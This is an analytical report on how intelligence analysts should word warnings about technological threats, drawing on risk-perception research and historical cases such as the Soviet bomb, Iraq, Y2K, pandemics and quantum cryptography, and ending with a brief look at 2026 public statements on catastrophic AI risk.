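The shock experiment's famous result has weak support. FORRT's database of repeated experiments lists no attempt to replicate it, and lists one failed attempt to replicate another experiment from the same paper, *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. In that experiment, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from a film star, and the kiss was more popular when they had only a 1 percent chance of getting their choice. In the replication, with more than 7,000 people, the low chance made the kiss slightly less popular.

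Sunstein, a legal scholar, asked 83 law students the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read only that the risk was of cancer, and others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful".

| Risk | Average payment, plain description | Average payment, gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71 | $133 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194 | $241 |

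The tenfold rise in risk increased payments by 173 percent with the plain description and by 81 percent with the gruesome one. That fits the theory, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. The highest available answer was "$800 or more", which may have held down the averages for the larger risk.

More studies have found that people barely distinguish between small probabilities even when nothing frightens them. In one study Sunstein cites, people would pay about the same to insure against a 1 in 100,000 risk as against a 1 in 10 million risk. Each person saw only one of the figures, and a small probability is hard to judge without another to compare it with.

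In other insurance experiments, people treated risks below a certain threshold as zero and would pay little or nothing to insure against them, but they would pay much more than the expected loss to insure against risks above it. A minister could therefore switch from consequence neglect to probability neglect after one vivid news story, although the risk had hardly changed.

The source of a danger also affects how people react. Peter Sandman and colleagues compared nuclear waste, which provokes outrage, with radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses. Outrage affected people's reactions almost as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk did. A virus released by terrorists will probably worry a minister more than an equally likely and equally deadly laboratory leak.

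Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, confirmed an earlier finding about feelings and risk across three technologies. People who think a technology is riskier tend to think it less useful, and people who think it more useful tend to think it less risky. A minister who has just heard how gene synthesis speeds up vaccine research may underrate its dangers, even though a technology can be both very useful and very dangerous.

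### Numbness to large death tolls

If every life counts equally, 100,000 deaths are a hundred times as bad as 1,000, or even worse if losses on that scale threaten a whole society. In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, a study of why the world ignores genocide, Slovic (2007) argues that people's feelings do not keep up with the death toll. He quotes the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who would have risked his life for one suffering man but said of nuclear war, "I am unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million."

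In an experiment Slovic describes, people decided how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 lives when a disease threatened 15,000 people, and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. People valued each life less when the disease threatened more people, probably because 9,000 looks small beside 290,000.

In one experiment, people who had just earned $5 could give some of it to a charity. They gave an average of $2.38 after reading about one hungry girl in Mali, $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people, and $1.43 after reading both. But when Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the comparison in 2023 with 1,004 people and hypothetical donations, participants said they would give no more after reading about one victim than after reading the statistics.

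A related idea has done better when retested. Hsee and Rottenstreich proposed in 2004 that people pay less attention to quantity when a choice involves their feelings. FORRT's *Music, Pandas, and Muggers* reports mixed results overall from the one attempt to repeat that work, but the attempt found a small effect supporting the idea in a comparison of music books with cash.

A moving story may be no better than plain facts at overcoming a reader's numbness. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested this on 1,654 people, some of whom read an AI-written letter from a person living with future climate change. The letters did no more than a plain factual report to increase support for climate policies or willingness to donate, and personalising them did not help.

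Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public. Officials may be less prone to both errors because they handle risks for a living, or more prone because they have less time. Slovic writes that his account needs further testing, but *Psychic numbing and mass atrocity* (Slovic, Zionts and colleagues, 2013) concludes that governments cannot rely on their feelings about mass deaths and should commit to a response in advance.

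### Frightening messages and feasible actions

Health campaigners have long argued about whether frightening people changes what they do. Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 papers on fear appeals in *Appealing to Fear* (2015). Frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, a modest effect. The average was 0.43 when the message also assured people that they could do something effective, and 0.21 when it did not.

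In *Threatening Communication* (2013), Peters, Ruiter and Kok found only six experiments that varied both the threat and people's ability to deal with it, and that measured behaviour. In those experiments, a more frightening message changed behaviour only when people had an effective action that they felt able to take.

The two reviews disagree about whether fear works on its own, but both support pairing a threat with a feasible action. Most of the evidence concerns people protecting their own health, for instance by giving up smoking, so it may not apply to ministers, who have to spend public money, usually on a danger that may never arrive. Still, a busy minister has good reason to set aside a warning if no response is possible.

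### False alarms and lost trust

The best evidence on false alarms comes from weather forecasting, where warnings are frequent enough to study. Simmons and Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), found that American tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent.

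People can decide badly when forecasters warn too rarely as well as when they warn too often. In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), participants used a computer's advice to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. They decided badly when the advice produced very many false alarms and also when it produced very few. Slightly reducing false alarms made no clear difference. Including the probability of freezing made participants more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions.

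When a warning doesn't include a probability, readers can assume a higher one than specialists would, as a survey about bird flu suggests. In October 2005 the epidemiologist Larry Brilliant brought together public health experts and technology experts to discuss the H5N1 virus. The survey, described in Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty*, asked them how likely the virus was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. Most of the health experts said around 10 percent, while the technology experts gave higher figures.

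The technology experts had probably noticed how worried the health experts were and assumed the probability was high. But a 10 percent chance was enough to worry about, since the group expected the virus to kill about 15 percent of those it infected. The press covered the threat heavily without reporting the probability. When no pandemic came, anyone who had understood the officials to mean 70 percent could fairly have called them alarmist.

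### Experiments on messages about AI

Critics also complain that warnings about catastrophic AI risk distract people from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* saying that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". An existential risk is one that threatens humanity's survival.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, that tested the complaint that such narratives do distract. One group read five news headlines, with opening text, about catastrophic risks from AI. Other groups read about present harms, such as bias, or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a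 quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

Ratings of present harms mostly held steady, and people still considered these harms more likely than catastrophe. The one possible exception was in the second experiment, where people who read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment.

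The results are good evidence that headlines about catastrophe don't make the public stop caring about present harms. They are much weaker evidence that governments will keep working on those harms. People can worry about two dangers at once, but ministers have limited time, and work on one danger leaves less of it for the other.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that warnings of catastrophe are also a poor way to rouse the public. The researchers showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest overall and those about children also did well, while those about existential risk came last of six themes. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want the public to demand action on AI, and the study measured how persuasive the messages were,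 not how accurate. An analyst who chose which threats to present by their popularity would mislead the minister about which ones matter.

A live event had a much larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. The median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50 to 70 percent. The audience had chosen to attend and was already very worried, so ministers might react differently. But the people who knew least changed their estimates most, which suggests that analysts should take special care with a minister's first briefing on a new technology.

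### Whether only alarm moves governments

An analyst who concludes that calm warnings don't work can find some support in Sunstein. He advises governments to stress the worst case and leave out the statistics when they want the public to take a real danger more seriously. In a later article, *Worst-Case Scenarios*, he repeats that people who focus on the worst case are likely to try to avoid it, though he warns that overreaction can be as serious a problem as neglect.

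That advice makes sense for simple precautions such as wearing seat belts, where overreacting does little harm. It is much riskier when the response could be a war or a ban on a useful technology. *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003) also treats public fear as a harm in itself, and attributes some unjustified and even counterproductive regulation to probability neglect.

Alarmist warnings also damage an agency's credibility. Suppose an agency follows 20 independent threats, each with a 5 percent chance of happening within ten years. On average one will happen, and there is a 36 percent chance that none will. If the agency presents all 20 as imminent, ministers will probably remember at least 19 false alarms. If it instead gives each a 5 percent chance and one happens, the outcome will match its forecasts.

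One successful pandemic warning would justify any number of embarrassing false alarms only if ministers were still listening when the pandemic came. The tornado study suggests that some would have stopped, although it covered households, not governments. No experiment described here shows that ministers act on calmly presented numbers either, so the history of real warnings is a better test of what persuades them to act.

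A simpler reason for analysts to avoid alarm is that exaggerating a danger to get a response is advocacy, which the American and British rules forbid. Intelligence writers have long argued about when to "sound the alarm" and when to avoid "crying wolf". Friedman and Zeckhauser think analysts can largely avoid this problem by giving the likelihood and consequences of each outcome and letting readers decide which are significant.

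### Choices for a briefing

The first sentence of a warning should give both the likelihood and the harm. The next should identify the decision the threat affects and when that decision is due. Nobody has tested this order on officials, but giving the likelihood and the harm together makes either one hard to overlook.

The opening needs only one main probability, followed immediately by the range and a comparison. Death tolls need a comparison too. For example, 1.8 million deaths is about three times the number in Britain in a normal year.

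Presenting several estimates of a risk can lead readers to focus on the highest. Sunstein describes an experiment in which the economist Kip Viscusi gave people a high estimate of a risk from one source and a low one from another. They gave more weight to the high estimate, whether it came from government or from industry. Analysts should still report serious disagreements, but say how much weight each estimate deserves.

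Deciding how often to repeat a warning is harder. If a threat has a 2 percent chance of happening over ten years, an agency that warns of it every month will almost certainly issue 120 warnings of something that never happens. Sunstein also cites studies in which people grew more worried about a small risk just by discussing it, even when most of what they heard was reassuring.

An analyst can limit both numbness and alarm by giving the threat a short standing entry in a regular report, with a line such as "unchanged since June", and saving full briefings for when the estimate changes, a decision is due or a new minister takes office. Ministers are more willing to listen after a disaster elsewhere, but they are also most likely to overreact then, so the analyst should say whether the disaster has changed the estimate.

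The best messenger has nothing to gain from the response. In Sandman's experiments, a trusted, neutral source could calm people considerably by comparing the risk with familiar ones and stating the level at which action was advisable. A company that sells vaccines, or an agency that would receive funding for the response, is a weaker messenger. The analyst who made the estimate should attend the briefing, perhaps with an outside scientist, because the minister's questions will reveal any misunderstanding.

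Analysts can also check for misunderstandings before they send a draft. *Issues in Science and Technology* recommends asking a few non-experts to put the message in their own words. If a colleague from another field reads "about 2 percent" and says it means the analysts expect an attack, the draft needs revision.

Decision points can stay within the rule against advocacy if analysts describe what each choice would change. Suppose an engineered virus has a 0.2 percent chance each year of killing a million people, and a vaccine factory would halve the deaths. Each year without the factory then costs an expected 1,000 lives:

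0.002 × 1,000,000 × 0.5 = 1,000

The analyst can report that figure beside the factory's price, the time it would take to build and the high probability that nobody will need it. The list of options should include doing nothing. The analyst should avoid words such as "must" and "urgent", because using them tells the minister what to choose.

### Two bad warnings and a better one

The following drafts concern bird flu in Britain in October 2005. The first would numb most readers:

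"H5N1 is still circulating in poultry. Efficient transmission between humans remains unlikely in the near term, but we cannot rule it out. Estimates of potential deaths vary widely and exceed 1,000,000 in some scenarios. We continue to monitor the situation."

The second would alarm them:

"A killer virus is one mutation away from sweeping the country. Hospitals would overflow within weeks, and families would die at home waiting for ambulances. It is a question of when, not if, and every day of delay will cost lives."

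Neither draft gives a probability. The first hides a million deaths behind "some scenarios" and offers the minister nothing to decide. The second implies that the pandemic is certain and demands immediate action without naming any. Because both describe the same threat, one paragraph can replace them:

"There is about a 10 percent chance that bird flu will start to spread easily between people by October 2008. It could then kill around 1.8 million people in Britain, three times the number who die here in a normal year. Ministers have to decide by December whether to order antiviral drugs. An order placed now would arrive within a year, but one placed after an outbreak began would probably miss the first wave. We have low confidence in these estimates. The death toll assumes that the virus would infect one person in five and kill 15 percent of those infected, and the actual toll could be much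 lower. We will report again in January, or sooner if the virus passes from one person to another and then to a third."

The 10 and 15 percent figures come from the 2005 survey, while the infection rate and the details about drugs are invented. On today's British scale a 10 percent chance is "highly unlikely", and a minister who saw only that phrase might well stop reading. By October 2008, H5N1 had not begun to spread easily between people. The replacement had implied a 90 percent chance of that outcome, so its readers would have had no reason to feel misled.

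## Which technology warnings were acted on and which were not

The history of real warnings is easy to misread, because people remember the ones that came before disasters and forget most of the others.

### How to sort warnings fairly

Judging warnings fairly requires knowing whether policy changed after each one and whether the threat occurred. Suppose analysts issue 100 warnings over several decades, each about a threat with a 10 percent chance of occurring. The government acts on half of them and, among those, prevents four out of five of the disasters that would otherwise have happened.

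| | Disaster | No disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Government acts on 50 warnings | 1 | 49 |
| Government ignores 50 warnings | 5 | 45 |

The government prevented four disasters by acting on warnings. A commission that investigated the six disasters that happened would find that officials had ignored warnings about five of them, and might conclude that officials never listen. A critic of government waste who examined the 50 warnings that officials acted on would find 49 apparent false alarms. Nobody would write about the 45 warnings that officials ignored without harm.

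A warning that was acted on is easiest to mistake for a false alarm when the precaution removes the threat. In 1991 geologists persuaded the Philippine authorities to evacuate tens of thousands of people from around Mount Pinatubo, and the eruption that followed showed why the evacuation was needed. When programmers repair faulty software before it fails, there is no such evidence, and sceptics can claim that it would have kept working without the repair.

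The five cases below sort as follows.

| | Threat arrived | Threat did not arrive, or has not yet |
|---|---|---|
| Policy changed substantially | None of the five | Iraq's weapons (2002), the year 2000 computer problem, quantum codebreaking |
| Policy changed little or only in part | The first Soviet atomic bomb (1949), pandemics before 2020 | None of the five |

The bottom-right cell is empty because of the choice of cases. Governments have surely ignored many warnings about technologies that came to nothing, but historians have had little reason to record those warnings.

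### The first Soviet atomic bomb

American analysts first estimated in October 1946 that the Soviet Union would probably produce an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces how their later estimates became more precise but less accurate. In the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), the agency's director told President Truman that a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" by mid-1950 at the earliest, and that the most probable date was mid-1953. Congress's atomic energy committee, the armed services and the State Department also received the estimate.

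The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, ten months before the "remotely possible" date and almost four years before the probable one.

The analysts were wrong mainly about Soviet uranium supplies. Pre-war geological surveys suggested the Soviet Union had little good ore, and the analysts trusted them over newer evidence. At the end of 1946, a chemical engineer in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that his factory was making very pure calcium for shipment to the Soviet Union. By January it was sending 30 tons a month, when the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure can separate uranium metal from ore, and nobody could think of another use for so much of it. The shipments implied Soviet factories might be producing 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts decided this was impossible because the estimated ore reserves could not support it.

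In a note attached to the July 1949 estimate, a State Department official also explained away signs that the Soviets had completed a plant for extracting plutonium, suggesting that they might have built it before they had any plutonium to extract. The bomb the Soviets tested the following month used plutonium.

The agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the error was only "a few months", according to Burr (2009). That was true only of the earliest date in the estimates, and the committee's chairman then read out the estimate of mid-1953. If the agency had stated a probability for each year, the two men would have had less to disagree about.

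The government still learned of the test within weeks, because a few officials had prepared in case one came early. Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* describes how Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, called in April 1947 for continuous monitoring of radioactivity in the upper atmosphere. That September the Army's chief of staff, Dwight Eisenhower, assigned the air force to detect foreign atomic explosions. By the spring of 1949 aircraft routinely carried filter papers over the northern Pacific to catch radioactive dust.

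The optimistic estimates made the work hard to fund. Northrup and Rock, who described the programme in the CIA's internal journal, report that its managers asked for $30 million, which was cut to $12 million and then to $6 million. On 3 September 1949 a filter paper triggered the system's 112th alert. The previous 111 had natural causes. Less than two weeks later, while scientists were analysing the dust, a Pentagon research board ordered the programme to stop spending, and the board's chairman had to reverse the order.

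One official complained about the CIA's December 1947 estimate, which called a Soviet bomb before 1953 doubtful. He thought such an optimistic finding would lull readers and give them no incentive to act. Northrup and Rock comment that the intelligence agencies had not yet decided that providing this incentive was not their job. Under today's rules, the official would be wrong to ask for a more frightening estimate, but he could fairly have asked how likely a bomb before 1953 was.

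Large changes in policy came only after the first Soviet atomic test. The test helped prompt NSC 68, an April 1950 report calling for much higher military spending.

### Iraq's weapons in 2002

The American National Intelligence Estimate *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (October 2002) stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably acquire a nuclear one before the decade ended unless other countries stopped it. It gave even odds that smallpox was part of Iraq's weapons programme.

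The agencies were much less sure about the worst outcomes. The declassified *Key Judgments* (King, 2003) lists high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, moderate confidence in the nuclear forecast, and low confidence about whether Saddam Hussein would secretly attack the United States or share such weapons with al-Qaeda. The agencies wrote that he might take that "extreme step" if he were desperate enough. Yet in a speech the same month as their assessment, President Bush warned that final proof might come as a mushroom cloud.

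After the United States led an invasion of Iraq in March 2003, inspectors found no significant weapons stockpiles and no nuclear programme. The presidential WMD Commission's *Case Study* of the failure blamed analysts for letting their suspicion harden into a presumption. It did not blame them for suspecting Iraq, which had used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors. Almost all the analysts' information about mobile biological weapons factories came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Doubts about him arose before Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented the case for war to the United Nations, but nobody told Powell.

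An earlier mistake in the opposite direction made this one more likely. In November 1990 the agencies had judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that it had been much closer than almost anyone expected. For the next decade, analysts tended to treat a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding things.

The warning may have had little to do with the decision to invade. The administration was making its case for war before the estimate existed, and senators had to ask why there wasn't one. Paul Pillar coordinated the agencies' assessments of Iraq from 2000 to 2005. In an article that the Carnegie Endowment's *Pillar of Truth* (2006) praised, he wrote that no policymaker in the administration asked him for one until a year into the war. Members of Congress relied on the estimate more. A week before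 their vote on using force, the CIA published an unclassified version that left out many of the secret version's caveats. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found the two versions strikingly different.

The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. Pillar thinks the commission asked the wrong question. In a discussion published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*, he argues that pressure rarely takes the form of an order, and that managers more readily approved assessments that suited the policy. He also suspects that, without such pressure, the main judgements about weapons would have been much the same but more carefully worded. If he is right, the more careful wording might have affected some votes in Congress, but probably not the president's decision.

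### The year 2000 computer problem

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would read "00" as 1900. Unlike the other four threats, this one had an exact date, and any programmer could demonstrate the fault. But nobody knew how much harm it would do.

Most of the early warnings about the Year 2000 computer problem came from outside the intelligence agencies. In 1996 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan commissioned a study and urged President Clinton to put an aide in charge of the response. Congress began holding hearings that year, and in February 1998 the president set up a council to direct the work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Year 2000 Computer Problem*.

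Intelligence analysts had the harder task of judging other countries. In *Written Statement by DDCI General John A Gordon* (Gordon, 1999), the CIA's deputy director warned the Senate that every country would suffer some failures and that China would probably have them in telecommunications, electric power and banking. But he said that information gaps prevented "confident judgments" about what was likely to happen. He saw no danger that computer errors would launch a missile.

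In October 1999, Lawrence Gershwin, the CIA's senior analyst for science and technology, told Congress that widespread Y2K computer failures were "highly likely" in Russia and Ukraine and raised the possibility of a nuclear meltdown, as reported in Nextgov's *CIA concerned about potential Y2K-induced nuclear accident* (1999). He described how a meltdown could happen but gave no probability for it. If a Russian power grid failed, a Soviet-designed reactor would normally shut down, but the shutdown might depend on digital controllers for pumps, valves or back-up generators, which could fail the same night. A reader could easily apply "highly likely" to the meltdown instead of the computer failures.

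American organisations spent about $100 billion on Y2K repairs, including $8.5 billion spent by the federal government. American specialists also went to Moscow to help the Russians protect missile-warning systems. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists hundreds of faults linked to the date change, including delayed Medicare payments and problems with an American spy satellite system, but no serious disruption.

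The committee judged that the spending was necessary, but it had promoted the repairs for two years and was not neutral. The best evidence against its judgment is that countries that started late and spent far less also escaped serious trouble. If the repairs had been all that prevented disaster, those countries should have fared much worse.

These countries are an imperfect comparison because many relied less on computers, copied repairs that others had worked out, or set their clocks back. Some also hid their problems. On an official international website, 32 countries reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported faults in many of them.

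Y2K has been called both a "false alarm" and a "disaster averted", and each description is partly right. In late 1998 and early 1999, specialists expected 2 to 3 percent of the chips built into machinery to fail. Tests at the end of 1999 put the figure at 0.001 percent, at least 2,000 times lower. The software repairs were mostly sensible, but some of the money spent on chips probably bought only reassurance.

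### Pandemic warnings before 2020

Intelligence agencies warned about pandemics for twenty years before COVID-19. In January 2000 the National Intelligence Council published an estimate that infectious diseases would be a growing threat to American security over the next two decades. The council's 2008 edition of *Global Trends* described how a new respiratory illness could spread around the world by 2025, probably starting in a crowded area where people lived close to animals, such as parts of China. The council considered bird flu the most likely cause but also named the SARS coronavirus. In January 2019 the director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, told the Senate that the world remained vulnerable to a pandemic that could cause mass death and damage the global economy.

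These warnings described what happened well, but none gave a probability. Coats's readers also could not tell from his warning whether the danger had grown since the previous year.

Governments acted on some warnings. In 2005 President Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for pandemic flu, and Congress provided most of it over the next year. The money paid for antiviral drugs, vaccine factories and a stock of masks. But hospitals used up many of the masks in the swine flu pandemic of 2009, and the government never fully replaced them. That pandemic was milder than officials had feared, and critics in Europe accused them of exaggerating it. The White House created an office for global health security after the Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, then merged it into another office in 2018.

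Britain made a different mistake by underestimating how deadly a new disease other than flu could be. In its 2017 risk register, the government ranked pandemic flu among the gravest dangers to the country and thought it could kill up to 750,000 people. It expected up to 100 deaths from other new infectious diseases. COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain, and the official inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

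After SARS, governments funded research on coronaviruses, and in 2013 the American defence research agency DARPA backed RNA vaccines when few investors were interested. This work helped vaccines reach the public within a year of the Covid-19 outbreak. Governments therefore acted on some of the warnings, but they let other defences run down and prepared too narrowly.

### Quantum computers and encryption

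Most online encryption relies on calculations that ordinary computers can't reverse in any useful time. Mathematicians have known since 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could reverse some of them, but nobody has built one yet.

In August 2015 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, told the people who run and supply the government's most sensitive computer systems that it would begin moving to quantum-resistant encryption "in the not too distant future". Its announcement, *Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite*, gave no date or likelihood for the threat. In *NSA Plans for a Post-Quantum World*, the security expert Schneier (2015) guessed that a practical quantum computer was 30 to 40 years away, but he still thought it was time to prepare.

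The cryptographer Michele Mosca has given the reason as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years for which a secret must stay secret, *y* the years needed to replace the encryption, and *z* the years until someone builds the machine. There is a problem if:

*x* + *y* > *z*

A spy service can record encrypted messages today and read them once it has a quantum computer that can break the encryption. Suppose a government replaces its encryption between 2015 and 2035, and some of its messages must stay secret for 25 years. Such a message sent in 2034 must stay secret until 2059, four years after the latest date in Schneier's guess. A threat that is very unlikely within ten years can therefore justify action now, and a policymaker would learn almost nothing from a likelihood for the next year alone.

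No quantum-resistant replacement had been approved in 2015. *More Details on the NSA Switching to Quantum-Resistant Cryptography* (Schneier, 2016) quotes the NSA's advice that vendors should wait for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to approve one, which the NSA would then require for vendors selling to national security systems. A government memo reproduced in *CNSS Issues Memo on Shift to Quantum-Resistant Cryptography* also let organisations keep using some older methods to spare them two expensive changes in quick succession.

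NIST ran an open international competition for cryptography that can resist quantum computers and published its first three standards in August 2024. By then, the White House had set 2035 as the target for removing most of the quantum risk from federal systems, and estimated the cost to civilian agencies at $7.1 billion over ten years. Major web browsers and messaging services already use the new methods to protect messages in transit. Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, are further behind, and so is hard-to-update equipment such as satellites and industrial controls. Under the NSA's timetable, new purchases for national security systems must generally support the new methods from January 2027.

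The threat has also come closer in theory. In 2019, researchers estimated that a quantum computer would need 20 million quantum bits, its basic units, to break a standard 2,048-bit RSA key. By 2025, one of them had cut the estimate to under a million.

In the quantum passage of its 2026 threat assessment, ODNI wrote that no country had yet built a quantum computer able to break current encryption and that the timeframe was "unclear". It described the possible harm to financial, medical and government secrets but gave no likelihood, even over ten years. It also didn't mention that messages can be recorded now and decrypted later, or how much of the old encryption had been replaced. A policymaker who read only that passage would learn that the threat was serious, but not whether the government was on course to meet it in time.

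ODNI could have quoted specialists' estimates. In a 2024 survey that Mosca helped run, their estimates of the chance of such a machine within ten years averaged roughly 19 to 34 percent, depending on how one interprets the answers.

### How well the main explanations fit

Scholars have mostly studied warnings of military attack, so these cases test their ideas on unfamiliar ground.

Roberta Wohlstetter argued in *Pearl Harbor* (1962) that American analysts had plenty of signs of a Japanese attack in 1941 but could not pick them out from the noise, the much larger mass of irrelevant or misleading information. Her account only partly fits the Soviet bomb. Steury notes that none of about 80 estimates written between 1946 and 1949 dealt solely with the atomic project, because analysts were absorbed by crises in Germany and elsewhere. But they had noticed the calcium shipments and understood their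 purpose, and they rejected this signal because it contradicted what they believed about uranium. On Iraq, analysts accepted noise as a signal because it agreed with their beliefs. Wohlstetter's theory hardly applies to quantum computers or the year 2000 problem, because anyone could read about those dangers.

In a 1978 article, Richard Betts argued that some intelligence failures are inevitable and that most of the blame lies with decision makers rather than collectors or analysts. The claim about blame fits pandemics well, but it does not fit the Soviet bomb, which Truman's analysts told him not to expect so soon, and it only partly explains what happened over Iraq. The claim that some failure is inevitable holds up better, because procedures that reduce one kind of error tend to increase another. For example, analysts who had underestimated Iraq in 1990 overestimated it in 2002.

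In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl compared attacks that succeeded with attacks that the authorities stopped. He found that broad strategic warnings seldom led to action, and that officials acted when they had specific warning and were receptive to it. The year 2000 problem and the vague pandemic warnings strongly support this finding. Quantum computing is harder to reconcile with it, since the NSA acted in 2015, when the threat had no date and no enemy was known to have the necessary machine. Dahl might reply that the NSA was especially receptive because the warning was its own.

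*Warning about War* (2020), by Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto, treats warning as an attempt to persuade, whose success depends on the credibility of the person warning, the content of the message and what the recipient already believes. This helps explain the response to the Iraq warning, which was confident and reached an administration that wanted to hear it. The Iraq case also shows that persuasiveness is a poor measure of a warning's quality, because that warning was the most persuasive of the five and the most wrong.

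In 2013 leaked documents led many cryptographers to suspect that the NSA had deliberately weakened an earlier encryption standard, and some wondered whether its 2015 warning had a hidden motive. The work went ahead anyway, probably because NIST held its competition in public and cryptographers around the world could try to break the candidates. This meant outsiders could trust the resulting standards even if they doubted the NSA's warning.

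Pillar told the Council on Foreign Relations that Americans "do not do expensive, risky things just based on warning" and instead wait for a disaster. His main example is New Orleans, where Congress provided $60 billion after the 2005 flood, which engineers had long predicted. The military build-up after the Soviet test fits his rule, and the invasion of Iraq fits loosely, since it followed the attacks of September 2001. But the United States spent $100 billion on the year 2000 problem without a disaster to prompt it.

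### What separates the cases

The table compares five features that might explain why governments acted.

| Case | Specific event and date | Time to act | Cost | Available remedy | Office able to order it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb | Clear event, wrong date | Less than analysts thought | Millions for detection | Detection, but not prevention | The air force, for detection |
| Iraq's weapons | Clear claims, rough date | Several years, on the agencies' own estimate | A war | Inspections or invasion | The president |
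| Year 2000 | Exact date, uncertain harm | Several years | About $100 billion | Known repairs | Every organisation, pushed by the president's council |
| Pandemics | Broad event, no date | Two decades | Billions, repeatedly | Partial | Divided among many agencies |
| Quantum computers | Clear event, no date | Probably more than a decade | Billions, mostly once | None approved until 2024 | The NSA, for national security systems |

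Cost alone doesn't distinguish the warnings that were acted on from those that weren't. The White House priced both pandemic flu preparations in 2005 and new encryption for civilian agencies in 2024 at $7.1 billion. The most expensive responses followed the warnings about Iraq and the Year 2000 computer problem.

Having a remedy and an office with the authority to order it seems to matter more. The air force could send up aircraft, companies could repair their own software, and the NSA could tell its suppliers what to sell. Each also had a definite task. Preparing for pandemics has no end date, and an unused mask stockpile looks like waste at every budget review. Preparing for an engineered virus would have the same disadvantage.

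There is good reason for a warning to name the office that would have to act, the measures available to it and the time each would take. However, those details won't keep policymakers from acting on a false warning. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US president was willing to act and had the means to do so, but the analysts' evidence was faulty.

Five cases can support only tentative conclusions, especially because they are not a random sample. All five became famous, and all concern the American or British government. The possible reasons for acting on a warning are also hard to separate. The year 2000 problem, for example, had a known remedy, an exact date and a presidential council, so nobody can tell which of these mattered most.

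Chance could also produce an impressive pattern. Suppose a feature has nothing to do with whether governments act, and is as likely to be present as absent in each case. The chance that it will match the response in all five cases is:

(1/2)⁵ = 1/32 ≈ 3%

A scholar who tries five such features has about a 15 percent chance of finding at least one perfect match, and one who tries twenty has about a 47 percent chance. Ratings like "clear" and "partial" leave room for judgement, which makes a false match even more likely.

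Intelligence agencies could assemble better evidence by keeping a register of every serious technology warning they issue, including those that officials ignored without harm. Each entry would give the probability, the readers, the response and the outcome.

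## What intelligence services have said about catastrophic AI risk

Several public warnings about AI appeared in 2026, but most gave no probability. To be useful, a warning needs a defined event, a likelihood, a confidence level, a time frame and some indicators to watch. The year's main public statements included very few of these.

### The annual threat assessment

In its March 2026 threat assessment, ODNI wrote about AI mostly in terms of competition, covering American leadership, advanced chips and China's aim of overtaking the United States by 2030. Two sentences concern human control of AI. ODNI wrote that "it is essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines" and that military and intelligence uses of AI carry risks that "require careful human engineering to appropriately mitigate risk of AI autonomy".

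ODNI told readers that keeping control of AI is essential, but neither sentence describes a specific event. Losing control could mean that a drone attacks the wrong target, or that people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system that is harming millions. ODNI gave no likelihood for either outcome, no confidence level and no indicators.

The analysts judged likelihood elsewhere in the document, even on matters that nobody can observe directly. They wrote that Chinese officials "probably fear" that a planned American missile shield will make Washington readier to use force, and that al-Qaeda "probably has between 15,000 and 28,000 members".

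The assessment mainly covers the coming year, which partly explains the omission. Analysts may have thought a catastrophic loss of control by March 2027 too unlikely to discuss. But ODNI also projected that the number of missiles able to strike the United States would rise from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, though that was an easier forecast because it extends existing weapons programmes. The introduction also allows for threats where attention now "may help head off greater threats in the future", and AI seems to qualify.

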